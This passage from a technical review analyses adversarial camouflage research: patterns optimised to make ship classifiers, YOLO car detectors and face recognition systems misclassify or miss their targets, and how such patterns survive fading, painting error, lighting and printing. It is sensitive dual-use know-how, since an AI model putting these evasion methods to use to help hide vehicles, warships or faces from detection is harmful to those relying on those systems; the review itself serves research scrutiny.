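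The result for contrast may depend on the fact that Kurakin and colleagues lowered the contrast of the entire image, which weakens the perturbation and the photographed object by the same factor. When the paint on a frigate fades, the pattern weakens but the windows, masts and waterline keep their contrast, so the network receives less evidence for "civilian" and the same amount for "military". If so, haze over the whole scene should harm a painted pattern less than fading of the paint by the same factor. This could also be tested digitally.

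However, contrast alone is not enough to fool the classifiers. In the September paper, Løkken and colleagues also filled the marked area of the frigates with a checkerboard, and all their classifiers still confidently returned "military".

The destruction rate can mislead when degradation is heavy. If noise is so strong that the network misclassifies every image, altered or not, no altered image returns to its correct class, and the destruction rate is zero, as if the perturbation had survived perfectly. Experimenters can detect this by applying the same noise to the clean images and reporting the network's accuracy on them, a control that Kumar and Agarwal's comparison lacks.

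### Change of colour

Some wear changes the colours relative to one another instead of weakening them all equally. One pigment may fade faster than another, or a crew may repaint the ship with the paint it has in store. A simple model of this replaces every colour in the pattern's palette with another and keeps the shapes the same.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tests this almost directly. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points, called seeds, so that each location belongs to its nearest seed. The researchers scattered 256 seeds over a square and gave each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette. They then optimised the seeds' positions but not their colours. The result looks like a military splinter pattern.

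Gradient methods need a design that changes smoothly, but a pixel's colour would jump as soon as a different seed became the nearest. The researchers therefore gave every pixel p a weighted mixture of all the colours, in which the weight of seed i is:

wᵢ(p) = exp(−dᵢ(p) / τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ(p) / τ)

Here dᵢ(p) is the distance from pixel p to seed i, and τ sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. The paper uses τ = 0.001, which is small enough that the nearest seed supplies nearly all of the colour and only the borders between cells are slightly soft.

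They optimised the seed positions against the detector YOLOv10b, using computer-generated scenes in which the pattern replaced people's clothing. The controls were random Voronoi patterns with the same palette and number of cells. The AP values in the table are averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than AP at 0.5 alone.

| Palette | AP, control patterns | AP, optimised patterns | Difference |
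|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

(The differences come from unrounded values.) The positions of the cells therefore had a large effect, including on other YOLO detectors. The researchers then kept the optimised positions but replaced the colours with those of another palette. All the patterns lost their adversarial effect and performed about as well as the random controls, so neither the shapes nor the colours were enough on their own to produce the effect.

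Swapping palettes is much more severe than ordinary fading. Suppose three greys have shades of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Fading with a = 0.5 turns them into 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, which keeps their order and the direction of every edge. A new palette might turn them into 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, which reverses the edges between the first two greys. A network that responds to the direction of an edge then receives a different pattern, even though the range of shades is the same. The failure after a swap therefore shows that careless repainting can make a pattern fail, but it does not show that an evenly faded pattern would fail.

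The researchers also changed one colour at a time in a single pattern from the Forest Spring palette, keeping the others fixed. The abstract calls the tolerance to such changes limited and gives the figure "≤ 0.17", which is a rise in AP, not the size of a permissible colour error. The detector's AP rose by about 0.17 when the researchers lightened a nearly black green until it was almost lime. Optimisation had lowered AP by 0.32 on average for this palette, so one badly wrong colour cancelled roughly half the effect.

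The change of colour was very large. The original green has red, green and blue values of 12, 20 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so its brightest channel is at only 8% of the maximum. The figure of 0.17 therefore shows how much damage a gross error can do, but not how much paint-mixing error the pattern can tolerate.

Other changes did little harm, and some helped. Making the same dark green more saturated had little effect, presumably because a nearly black colour looks much the same either way. Shifting a brighter green towards cyan strengthened the pattern, while shifting it further towards purple weakened it. The shift towards cyan could help because the researchers had fixed the palette in advance and optimised only the positions, so the colours were not necessarily the best ones for the attack.

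For the frigates, changes of hue matter less than changes of brightness because the September paper used greyscale images. A classifier given such images cannot respond to a shift from green to cyan if the brightness stays the same. It would respond to the lightening of a dark green, the change that also did the most damage in the Fraunhofer study. That study was entirely digital and left the calibration of real colours to later work.

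### Painting error

A painter may put an edge in the wrong place, make a stripe too wide or tilt it. If stripes of width w cover a surface and each edge is off by a distance e, about e/w of the surface has the wrong shade. An error of 5 centimetres affects 5% of a hull with stripes one metre wide, and an error of 2 millimetres affects 20% of a face with stripes one centimetre wide. When a stripe is tilted, its displacement grows along its length. A tilt of 2 degrees moves the far end of a ten-metre stripe by about 35 centimetres.

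*Adversarial Camouflage*, the study of attacks on face recognition, tests the effect of small errors of this kind with a neighbourhood check. Its designs are stripes or chevrons, described by their colours, width and angle. The researchers made ten slightly different versions of each optimised pattern and measured how much the recognition accuracy changed.

For seven of the ten networks, the accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. It changed by 4.3 points for IResNet-100, 3.7 for a version of FaceNet trained on the CASIA-WebFace dataset, and 3.6 for TransFace, a transformer. The researchers suggest that IResNet-100 and TransFace require a more precisely chosen pattern. They attribute the difference between the two versions of FaceNet to their different training data. The figures are absolute changes, so they do not show whether the altered patterns worked better or worse.

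The check covered only very small errors. Colours changed by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale (about 1.6%), which is the amount the researchers elsewhere allow for natural variation in photographs. The width changed by at most 5 and the angle by at most 2. The paper does not state the units, but pixels and degrees seem most likely. Someone painting a face with a brush could easily make larger errors.

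A small change in accuracy may also mean that the pattern had little effect to lose. IResNet-50's accuracy, for example, changed by only 0.5 points in the neighbourhood check, but the model recognised more than 93% of faces even under several of the best patterns. The share of each pattern's effect that remained after the error would be more informative.

The same study includes a rougher test with larger errors. To get realistic pictures, the researchers used GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT to draw the patterns onto 92 photographs. It changed the widths, angles and colours of the stripes somewhat, and the researchers likened these changes to the mistakes people make when they apply make-up.

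The study gives the average recognition accuracy for six optimised patterns in these redrawn pictures and with the exact pattern laid flat over the photograph. Accuracy was 6 to 7 points higher in the redrawn pictures for three patterns and almost unchanged for a fourth. The other two patterns were more effective when redrawn, with accuracy 3 and 12 points lower. Inexact copying therefore did not consistently weaken the patterns. However, the flat overlays and the redrawn pictures used different photographs, and one average covers four networks while the other covers ten, so some of these differences may have nothing to do with the redrawing.

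The patterns lost much more of their effect when they were physically painted on people's faces. That trial also changed the lighting, pose and camera, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from inaccurate painting.

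## Optimising a pattern to withstand degradation

A designer who expects the paint to fade can include faded versions of the pattern in the optimisation. Expectation over transformation does this by minimising the average loss over many distorted images instead of the loss on one clean image. For the frigate, we can use the loss L = −ln p, where p is the classifier's confidence that the ship is civilian. L is zero when p = 1 and grows as p falls.

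Ordinary optimisation looks for the pattern x that minimises L(x). Expectation over transformation looks for the pattern that minimises

E_{t∼T} [ L(t(x)) ]

Here t is a single distortion, such as a fade or a blur; T is the range of distortions the designer has chosen, with a probability for each; and E is the average over T. There are usually too many distortions to try them all, so at each step the computer draws a few new ones at random and averages their gradients.

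Suppose the designer has two candidate patterns and considers three equally likely conditions.

| Condition | Civilian confidence, A | Loss, A | Civilian confidence, B | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undistorted | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| faded | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| blurred | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| average | 0.46 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Pattern A is better on the clean image, but it fools the classifier in only one of the three conditions. Pattern B fools it in all three and has the lower average loss, so expectation over transformation selects B.

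The choice depends on the probabilities the designer assumes. If the designer assumed that 98% of photographs would be undistorted, 1% faded and 1% blurred, the average loss would be 0.04 for A and 0.11 for B, so the method would select A. A navy that underestimates how fast its paint fades could therefore select the fragile pattern even with this method.

### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, in response to evidence that adversarial images stop working when the viewpoint changes. They accepted the evidence but attributed the failure to the techniques used to make the images. The second term in their objective penalises visible differences from the original object. A navy could leave this term out, since a painted pattern doesn't need to be inconspicuous.

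They optimised and tested all the patterns on the Inception-v3 classifier. In the simplest experiment, they altered 1,000 photographs to make the classifier assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class, then tested each photograph under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier returned the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of the trials.

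They then optimised the surface colours of ten computer models of objects, with 20 target classes for each. The average success rate was 83.4% over 100 random poses per object. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, so the method failed badly on some objects.

Finally, they printed a turtle and a baseball in 3D, took 100 photographs of each while moving around it, and obtained these results:

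| Object | Target class returned | Another wrong class returned | Correct class returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The experiment had no control pattern, but the choice of target partly makes up for that. An arbitrary bold pattern might well make a classifier miss a turtle, but it would seldom make it return "rifle" in 82 photographs out of 100.

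The experiment refutes the claim that a change of viewpoint always destroys the effect. It does not address the stop-sign researchers' point about detectors, and it did not test transfer, since the only target model was the source model.

For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues simulated changes in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours, using crude ranges instead of measurements. The lighting could multiply every shade by 0.5 to 2 and shift it by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate colour error could multiply each of the red, green and blue values by 0.7 to 1.3 and shift it by up to another 0.15.

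In the fading model used for the frigate, a fade that leaves 70% of the contrast around a mean shade of 0.5 multiplies every shade by 0.7 and adds 0.15, which is well within these ranges. A fade that leaves 50% multiplies by 0.5 and adds 0.25. The ranges include this only when both shifts are near their maximum in all three colours, so the optimisation would hardly ever have sampled it. Crude ranges can happen to cover some wear, but heavy fading would need to be included deliberately.

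### Choosing colours that a printer can reproduce

An older method deals with printing separately. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), who made eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, described a non-printability score in *Accessorize to a Crime*. For a pixel of colour q, the score is the product of its distances from every colour c in a set C of printable colours:

NPS(q) = Π_{c∈C} |q − c|

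A pixel's score is the product of the distances between its colour and each printable colour, so it is zero if the pixel's colour is printable. The designer sums the scores of all the pixels in the pattern and adds this sum to the loss. Suppose a printer has only three greys, with shades of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel of shade 0.5 scores 0, while a white pixel, of shade 1, scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The optimisation therefore pushes the white pixel towards 0.8.

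The score measures the design only as printed. The frigate's stripes, with shades of 0.2 and 0.8, would score zero even if the paint were certain to lose half its contrast within a year. The score also leaves out glare from the sun, which can make a dark stripe on a glossy hull look as bright as a light one, whatever colour the designer chose. It treats each pixel separately, so it cannot detect a blurred edge or a crooked stripe.

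Sharif and colleagues also used a colour map to correct the printer's errors. Athalye and colleagues could not rely on a fixed correction because their printer's colours varied from one print to the next. They treated the error as another random distortion that the pattern had to withstand. A designer can combine the two approaches by restricting the palette to printable colours and simulating how those colours might change.

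### Degrading filters for the frigate patterns

In April 2020, Løkken and colleagues in the Norwegian group tried a version of this on ships, adding degrading filters to the training of new generators. In such an arrangement, the classifier receives the pattern only after the filter has damaged it, so the generator improves by producing designs that survive the damage. According to the abstract, initial results indicate that the filters "may" increase robustness.

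That is weak support, because the abstract gives no success rates for the new patterns and does not name the filters. If the group tested each pattern with the filter it had trained on, we would expect an improvement and could infer little from it about other kinds of wear. The abstract also does not report how the new patterns performed when fresh, which also matters.

In September 2020, Løkken and colleagues used 90% opacity and a blurred border to imitate paint, which is a milder form of the same idea. Both settings are fixed, so in terms of expectation over transformation, T contains a single distortion.

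The blur is quite strong for a painted edge. Its standard deviation is 3 pixels, so most of the transition from bare hull to pattern takes place over about 6 pixels. The images are about 1,000 pixels wide, so if a frigate 130 metres long fills the width, 6 pixels cover about 0.8 metres of hull. A painter using masking tape leaves an edge a few millimetres wide. The reduction in opacity, however, may be too small, since a hull may well lose more than a tenth of its contrast in a year at sea. The test images have the same opacity and blur as the training images, so the experiment does not show what happens under heavier wear.

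### Car camouflage for changing distance, weather and light

Most work on varied viewing conditions concerns cars. In 2022, Suryanto and colleagues published DTA, which used a neural network as its renderer to reproduce effects such as shadows. They followed it in 2023 with ACTIVE, discussed above, which has a better way of laying the texture over the bodywork. Both now serve mainly as baselines for newer designs.

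In August 2025, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* identified two problems in averaging over views. A distant car covers few pixels, so each picture provides gradients for only scattered points on its surface. The method copies these gradients to neighbouring points, which keeps the design continuous. Pictures from different angles may also produce opposing gradients for the same point. The method removes the conflicting parts and gives priority to the views in which the camouflage works worst. The two steps together lowered YOLOv3's AP from 0.12 to 0.02.

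The researchers tested their design and several older ones in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows YOLOv3's AP for some of the conditions.

| Camouflage | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | Noon | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| DTA | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| ACTIVE | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| gradient calibration | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

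The abstract reports gains of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles in "attack success rate", but these are differences in AP, in percentage points, from the best earlier design. Average AP over all distances was 15.99% with that design and 2.53% with the new one. The figures at 10 metres are identical to those the paper gives for sunset, so the researchers apparently varied the distance only at sunset. The paper gives no results for, say, fog at 15 metres.

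All three designs in the table worked at least as well in fog as at noon, although fog lowers the contrast of the paint. Fog also lowers the contrast of the rest of the car, and the result fits the earlier suggestion that haze over a whole scene should harm a pattern less than fading of the paint alone. The simulation did not include faded paint, so it cannot confirm that fading does more harm.

The camera's height mattered more. With the camera level with the car, the AP was 0.13 for the new design, compared with 0.03 or less from every higher position. For ACTIVE, the AP was 0.65 at car level and zero from 45 degrees upwards. The researchers attribute this to parts without camouflage, such as tyres, which are visible from the side but not from above. A camera on another ship is also almost level with a frigate, and the frigate's masts, radar and windows are visible from there.

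### Optimising for the worst conditions

*R-PGA* (March 2026) is the method mentioned earlier that concentrates on the worst conditions instead of the average. It found that three earlier camouflages all tended to fail at the same camera angles, and suggests that the car's shape and uncovered parts make these angles hard. Easy angles then dominate early in the optimisation, and the design never improves much at the hard ones.

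The remedy is to draw the hard conditions more often. The method keeps a running score sᵢ of the loss in each condition i and draws that condition with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the method favours the hard conditions. With τ = 1 and the losses of pattern A above (0.01, 1.20 and 2.30), the optimisation would draw the undistorted image 7% of the time, the faded one 23% and the blurred one 70%. It would therefore spend most of its effort on A's worst condition.

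The other main change is a more realistic simulation. The researchers reconstructed the car from photographs as a cloud of small translucent blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, and separated the colour of the surface from the light falling on it. They could then show the same paint under different lighting during the optimisation. This separation contributed more than the focus on hard conditions. The average AP over six detectors rose to 0.126 without the separation, but only to 0.097 without the focus on hard conditions.

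The researchers prove that their sampling minimises a smooth upper bound on the worst loss across the listed conditions, which are camera angles, distances and lighting. The list does not include rust or faded pigment, so even a perfect worst-case optimisation would not ensure that the pattern withstands them.

### Does the robustness extend beyond the simulation?

The design from August 2025 provides a good test because *R-PGA* compares its own camouflage with it both in simulation and on a 1:24 model car. The plain car's AP differs between tests, so the next table gives the AP under each camouflage as a percentage of the plain car's AP. A lower percentage means a stronger effect. All figures are for YOLOv3, the source model for the two newest designs.

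| Camouflage | 2025 simulation, five weather conditions | 2026 simulation | 2026 model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 71% | 66% | 91% |
| ACTIVE | 45% | 37% | 36% |
| gradient calibration (2025) | 3% | 23% | 62% |
| relightable rendering (2026) | – | 4% | 31% |

(A second table in the 2026 paper assigns some of the simulation results to different methods. The percentages here follow its main comparison.)

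Both new designs performed best in their own designers' simulations and lost much of their effect on the model car. ACTIVE performed almost the same in the two 2026 tests. It clearly beat the 2025 design on the model car, although it had been far weaker in both simulations. The simulations therefore overstated the progress made since 2023.

Lighting accounts for much of the reversal. These are the AP values on the model car:

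| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| gradient calibration (2025) | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| relightable rendering (2026) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The 2025 design was as good as ACTIVE in normal light but, as mentioned earlier, failed in low light, even though its designers had reported an AP of 0.02 for a simulated night. A darkened rendering is evidently a poor substitute for a photograph taken in dim light. The 2026 design held up better, but its AP still doubled between normal and low light, even though its optimisation included varied lighting.

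The comparison has two weaknesses. The 2025 design was made for an Audi e-tron, but the 2026 trial used a model of an Audi Q5, so the pattern may have fitted badly. The designers of a competing method also ran the trial. But three people worked on both papers, including the lead author of the 2025 one, so deliberate mishandling of the older design seems unlikely.

The choice of renderer probably explains part of the optimism. The 2025 method pasted its rendered car onto backgrounds from CARLA and then tested the design in CARLA. For its digital test, *R-PGA* reconstructed the car from CARLA images and also tested in CARLA. A design can exploit the way a simulator draws shadows or reflections, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal this. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) kept the two further apart, with one renderer for the optimisation and a more realistic, physics-based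 one for the evaluation, but it did so in place of real-world tests. Only real objects remove the problem, as in the full-size trial by Di, Cai and colleagues, in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*

### What robustness costs

If the optimisation always found the best possible pattern, a pattern optimised for the clean image would do at least as well on that image as one optimised for an average over random distortions. Optimising for robustness would then either reduce the pattern's strength on the clean image or leave it unchanged. Real optimisations often stop at a mediocre solution, so in practice the random distortions might increase that strength.

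The drawback with the clearest evidence is that the pattern becomes more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger change to the object. Rotation alone, for example, requires a smaller change than rotation, shifting and scaling together. They also point out that no pattern can withstand some distortions, such as replacing every pixel with a random value.

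A frigate's pattern is already conspicuous, so a navy would care more about any loss of strength. The model-car results show no sign of such a loss, since the 2026 design was the best in normal light as well as in strong and low light, but the designs differ in many ways besides robustness. To measure the loss, an experimenter would have to optimise two patterns by the same method, one with distortions and one without, and compare them on clean images. None of these studies reports that comparison for a fresh, visible pattern.

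### Real ageing

None of these studies tests paint or film that has aged. The Norwegian patterns exist only in images, and the model-car trials varied the viewpoint and lighting but not the age of the stickers. The published claims of robustness reviewed here are based on simulated wear or no wear at all, though a navy could have tested weathered paint without publishing the results.

Athalye and colleagues stress that their method gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of distortions, and suggest modelling the real conditions more precisely when more certainty is needed. An experimenter could do this for fading without painting a ship, by exposing panels of ordinary marine paint for a year, photographing them beside fresh ones, and measuring how much each shade had changed. Applying the measured changes to a finished pattern would show whether the designer's assumed fade was close enough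 to the real one. Rust, peeling and patchy repainting would need photographs of whole sections of hull, because their effect depends on where they occur as well as how much they change the colour.

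## Tests on painted faces and a wrapped car

Test panels would show how paint ages, but not how a detector responds to a whole object outdoors. Di and colleagues tested that response with a full-size car, in a March 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

The pattern came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Vehicle robust adversarial texture generation based on data augmentation* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2025). To make it robust, the group trained it on scenes of varying brightness and contrast, and after each round of training added noise meant to imitate real conditions. The source model was YOLOv3.

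### Fitting the pattern to a Peugeot

The group had optimised the pattern for a computer model of one car but had to wrap a different one, a Peugeot 307. They matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, then moved, rotated and scaled the pattern separately for each part and blended the seams.

The existing artwork was made for a 1:24 model, so it had to be enlarged to 24 times the length and 576 times the area to fit the full-size car. A neural network called SwinIR filled in the missing detail by predicting what a sharper picture would look like. This process does not favour detail that misleads a detector.

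Before printing, they checked the colours with a variant of the non-printability score that uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour. They chose a matte film to limit glare. They report neither the score nor the colours of the finished film.

The researchers pointed the car north, south, east and west in turn. Each time, they photographed it from all sides at two distances, and from a rooftop about two storeys up. This gave 394 photographs in total, counting both the plain and the wrapped car. They ran six detectors on these photographs at a confidence threshold of 0.25, using publicly available weights trained on COCO. AP in the table is calculated at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

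| Detector | AP, plain | AP, wrapped | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80% | 94.06% | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67% | 95.93% | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.04% | 97.21% | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 99.50% | 98.43% | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 99.50% | 98.50% | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40% | 92.00% | 13.60% | 10.40% |

YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car about four times as often as the plain one. The newer YOLO versions were less affected. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one, but their AP, which measures something different from the miss rate, still fell.

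Several of these changes could be due to chance. Di and colleagues do not state how many of the photographs show the wrapped car. If half of them do, the 95% margin of error on the change in miss rate is about 6 percentage points for YOLOv5, well below the 13-point rise. For YOLO11, the margin is about 5 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. The falls for SSD and Faster R-CNN are also within the margin of error. The true margins are probably wider, because many photographs of one car provide less evidence than the same number of photographs of different cars.

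Even when the detectors found the wrapped car, their confidence was sometimes lower. In one example, it fell from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the threshold.

### Simulation, scale model and real car

Di and colleagues also report results from a simulation and a scale model. Each cell in the next table gives the value for the plain car, then the camouflaged one. AP here is the stricter average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

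| Detector | Test | Miss rate | Precision | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | simulation | 28.78% → 59.50% | 78.39% → 52.12% | 59.52% → 23.31% |
| | scale model | 31.56% → 19.84% | 97.40% → 45.13% | 63.40% → 46.81% |
| | real car | 3.87% → 17.00% | 98.83% → 93.44% | 88.10% → 86.14% |
| YOLOv8 | simulation | 29.20% → 63.20% | 77.14% → 50.73% | 57.55% → 22.88% |
| | scale model | 39.66% → 47.29% | 90.31% → 41.83% | 60.17% → 35.04% |
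| | real car | 4.66% → 10.50% | 97.34% → 91.46% | 87.85% → 88.40% |
| RT-DETR | simulation | 13.09% → 63.27% | 83.43% → 57.49% | 70.71% → 24.61% |
| | scale model | 32.78% → 62.78% | 99.84% → 98.58% | 57.04% → 34.43% |
| | real car | 0.00% → 2.50% | 97.59% → 97.98% | 88.30% → 90.72% |

They say the camouflage's effect weakens steadily from simulation to scale model to real car. The AP column supports this, but the miss rates don't always fit the pattern. On the scale model, YOLOv5 missed fewer of the camouflaged cars than of the plain ones, which their summary doesn't mention. However, its precision fell from 97% to 45%, so more than half of the boxes it returned were wrong.

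The summary also leaves out that the stricter AP rose slightly for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on the real car. Camouflage is unlikely to make a car easier to find, so other differences between the two sets of photographs probably affected the result about as much as the camouflage did.

YOLOv5 also missed the plain car more often in the simulation (29% of the time) than outdoors (4%). A pattern may cause errors more easily in scenes where the detector already misses many plain cars. If we assume that every car missed when plain was also missed when camouflaged, the pattern hid about 43% of the cars that YOLOv5 could otherwise detect in the simulation, and about 14% outdoors. The effect was therefore roughly two thirds smaller outdoors, even after allowing for the harder scenes in the simulation.

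The simulated figures are not very stable either. Cai and colleagues reported that the pattern lowered YOLOv5's precision from 75.4% to 36.2%. In the 2026 simulation, what appears to be the same pattern lowered it only to 52.1%. The two results differ by 16 points, about three times the drop in precision on the real car.

### Evening and drone photographs

In a second session, Di and colleagues took 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5%, and SSD in none. The researchers conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera no longer records its fine detail.

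This is plausible, and low light also ruined one of the camouflages on the 1:24 model car. But SSD found the camouflaged car in every evening photograph. There were no evening photographs of the plain car for comparison, but in daylight SSD missed it 14.1% of the time. If poor light had completely cancelled the camouflage, we would expect SSD to miss the camouflaged car about as often as the plain one. The evening photographs were probably easier for some other reason, such as distance or angle.

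They also took 26 photographs from a drone. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, and Faster R-CNN labelled it a bottle. YOLOv9 and DETR, which were not part of the main test, both labelled it a cell phone. They infer that the camouflage works especially well from above, where the camera sees mostly the patterned roof and few wheels or windows.

The simulated car camouflages also tended to work better from above, so the explanation may be right. However, the drone test has no miss rates, so we cannot tell from the strange labels how common such errors were. It also has no photographs of the plain car, and detectors trained mostly on street-level pictures might mislabel any car seen from directly overhead.

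### Which causes the test can separate

At least six things could have weakened the pattern or distorted the comparison: the shape of the new car, the enlargement, the printing, the outdoor light, the newer detectors, and the week between photographing the car plain and photographing it wrapped, while the film was in production. Di and colleagues mention all of these, but their design isolates only the effect of the choice of detector.

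All six detectors processed the same photographs, so light or printing alone cannot explain why YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car more often than YOLO11 did. The effect on YOLOv5 itself was also smaller outdoors than in simulation, which cannot be due to a newer detector. The test omitted YOLOv3, the source model, although running it on the existing photographs would have taken almost no extra work. If the pattern had still fooled YOLOv3 on the real car, that would have shown that the design survived printing and that the weak results were mainly a failure of transfer.

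The shape of the car, the size of the artwork, the printing and the light all changed at once. The group could have separated some of these by rendering the finished artwork on a computer model of the Peugeot. A strong effect there would have pointed to the printing or the light, and a weak one to the new shape or the enlargement. They turned the car to face four ways, so they could also have compared photographs by the direction of the sun, but they report only the pooled results.

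The week's delay affects the baseline. Photographing the plain car again after removing the film would have shown how much the results vary from day to day. The researchers suggest the delay as one reason SSD and Faster R-CNN missed fewer wrapped cars.

Cai and colleagues did not wrap the Peugeot in a control pattern, although they had tested one in simulation. That pattern, a texture of random noise, lowered the mean precision of five detectors from 72.5% to 61.2%. The optimised pattern lowered it to 42.9%, so random noise alone produced 38% of the drop. DAS, an earlier optimised camouflage, lowered precision only to 65.3%, less than the noise did, though Cai and colleagues were testing a competitor's pattern. The optimisation may also not explain all of the 13-point rise in YOLOv5's misses on the real car.

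### Twenty painted faces

The trial in *Adversarial Camouflage* did include a control pattern. A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To compare two photographs, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If it exceeds a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person.

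The researchers wanted one pattern that would work on any face. They made each stripe or chevron at least a sixteenth as wide as the image so that an ordinary person could paint the pattern. At each step, the computer laid the pattern at 40% opacity over photographs of many people, compared the results with reference embeddings of the same people, and adjusted the pattern to lower the similarity.

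They ran this search ten times from random starting points for each of four source models, because a single search can get stuck on a poor design. A restricted version of the search kept the colours close to a fixed palette.

Three painters applied the patterns to 20 people with water-based paint and paint sticks, taking five to ten minutes per pattern. The researchers took 800 photographs, showing each person in five poses, at two distances and under four conditions: no paint, a random pattern, an optimised stripe pattern from the fixed palette, and an optimised chevron pattern with free colours. People who wore glasses sat for another set without them, which brought the total to 1,120.

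The table compares the trial with the earlier test, in which GPT-5.2 drew the same patterns onto photographs. The figures are averages over ten recognition networks.

| Pattern | Accuracy, generated images | Accuracy, real faces |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| random | 0.880 | 0.949 |
| optimised stripes, fixed palette | 0.693 | 0.828 |
| optimised chevrons, free colours | 0.262 | 0.802 |

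Both optimised patterns lowered accuracy clearly more than the random one on real faces, so the optimisation had an effect outside the simulation. The chevrons lowered accuracy by 0.62 more than the random pattern on generated images, but by only 0.15 more on real faces, about a quarter as much. The stripes kept about two thirds of their advantage, which fell from 0.19 to 0.12. We therefore cannot predict the real effect by multiplying the simulated effect by one fixed factor.

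On average, the patterns stayed in the same order of strength, which the researchers present as a point in favour of their simulation. This is modest evidence, because three patterns would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The gap between the two optimised patterns also shrank from 0.43 to 0.03. The stripes worked slightly better than the chevrons on three of the ten networks, although the chevrons had worked better on all ten with generated images.

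The researchers also write that the simulation generally preserved the order of the networks, but for the chevrons the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.4. It would be 1 if the order were identical and about 0 if it were random. IResNet-18 and the FaceNet trained on the VGGFace2 dataset had almost the same accuracy on generated images, 0.168 and 0.162. But on real faces, IResNet-18 had the highest accuracy of the ten networks, 0.972, and this FaceNet had the lowest, 0.487. The networks' construction and training data may help to explain that difference.

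### Why accuracy recovered on real faces

Suppose two photographs of the same unpainted person have a similarity of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.3. If paint lowers the similarity to 0.4, the system still recognises the person, and accuracy does not change. If the unpainted photographs had a similarity of 0.5 because of poor light, the same loss of 0.3 would lower it to 0.2, which is below the threshold.

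Something like this probably happened in the trial, where the paint lowered the similarities noticeably but often not far enough to cross the threshold. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took all of each person's pictures on the same day. The generated images were based on a public collection of much more varied photographs.

Accuracy without paint was 0.995 in both tests, but the tests may not have been equally easy, because accuracy does not measure how far above the threshold the pairs are. The drop from generated images to real faces therefore has at least two causes, a weaker pattern and easier photographs. Generating painted versions of the 20 participants' own unpainted photographs would have kept the difficulty of the photographs constant.

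The researchers also set each network's threshold using that day's unpainted photographs. A system with a stricter threshold would fail to recognise faces more often. Several participants reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern, and the researchers suggest that a strict threshold may be the reason. They do not say how many participants had this problem or whether the random pattern had the same effect.

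### Does simple simulation predict realistic results?

Few groups can wrap a car or paint 20 people for every new design, so most testing will remain digital. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic digital test, *REAP*, from 14,651 traffic signs in ordinary street photographs. For each sign, they worked out its angle to the camera and how the light had changed its colours, so that a program can insert a patch at the same angle and in the same light.

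The lighting step changes every shade P of the patch to

P' = αP + β

They estimated α and β from the sign itself. β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus β. If these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55 on a shaded sign, β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. A black part of the patch then becomes 0.15 and a white part becomes 0.55.

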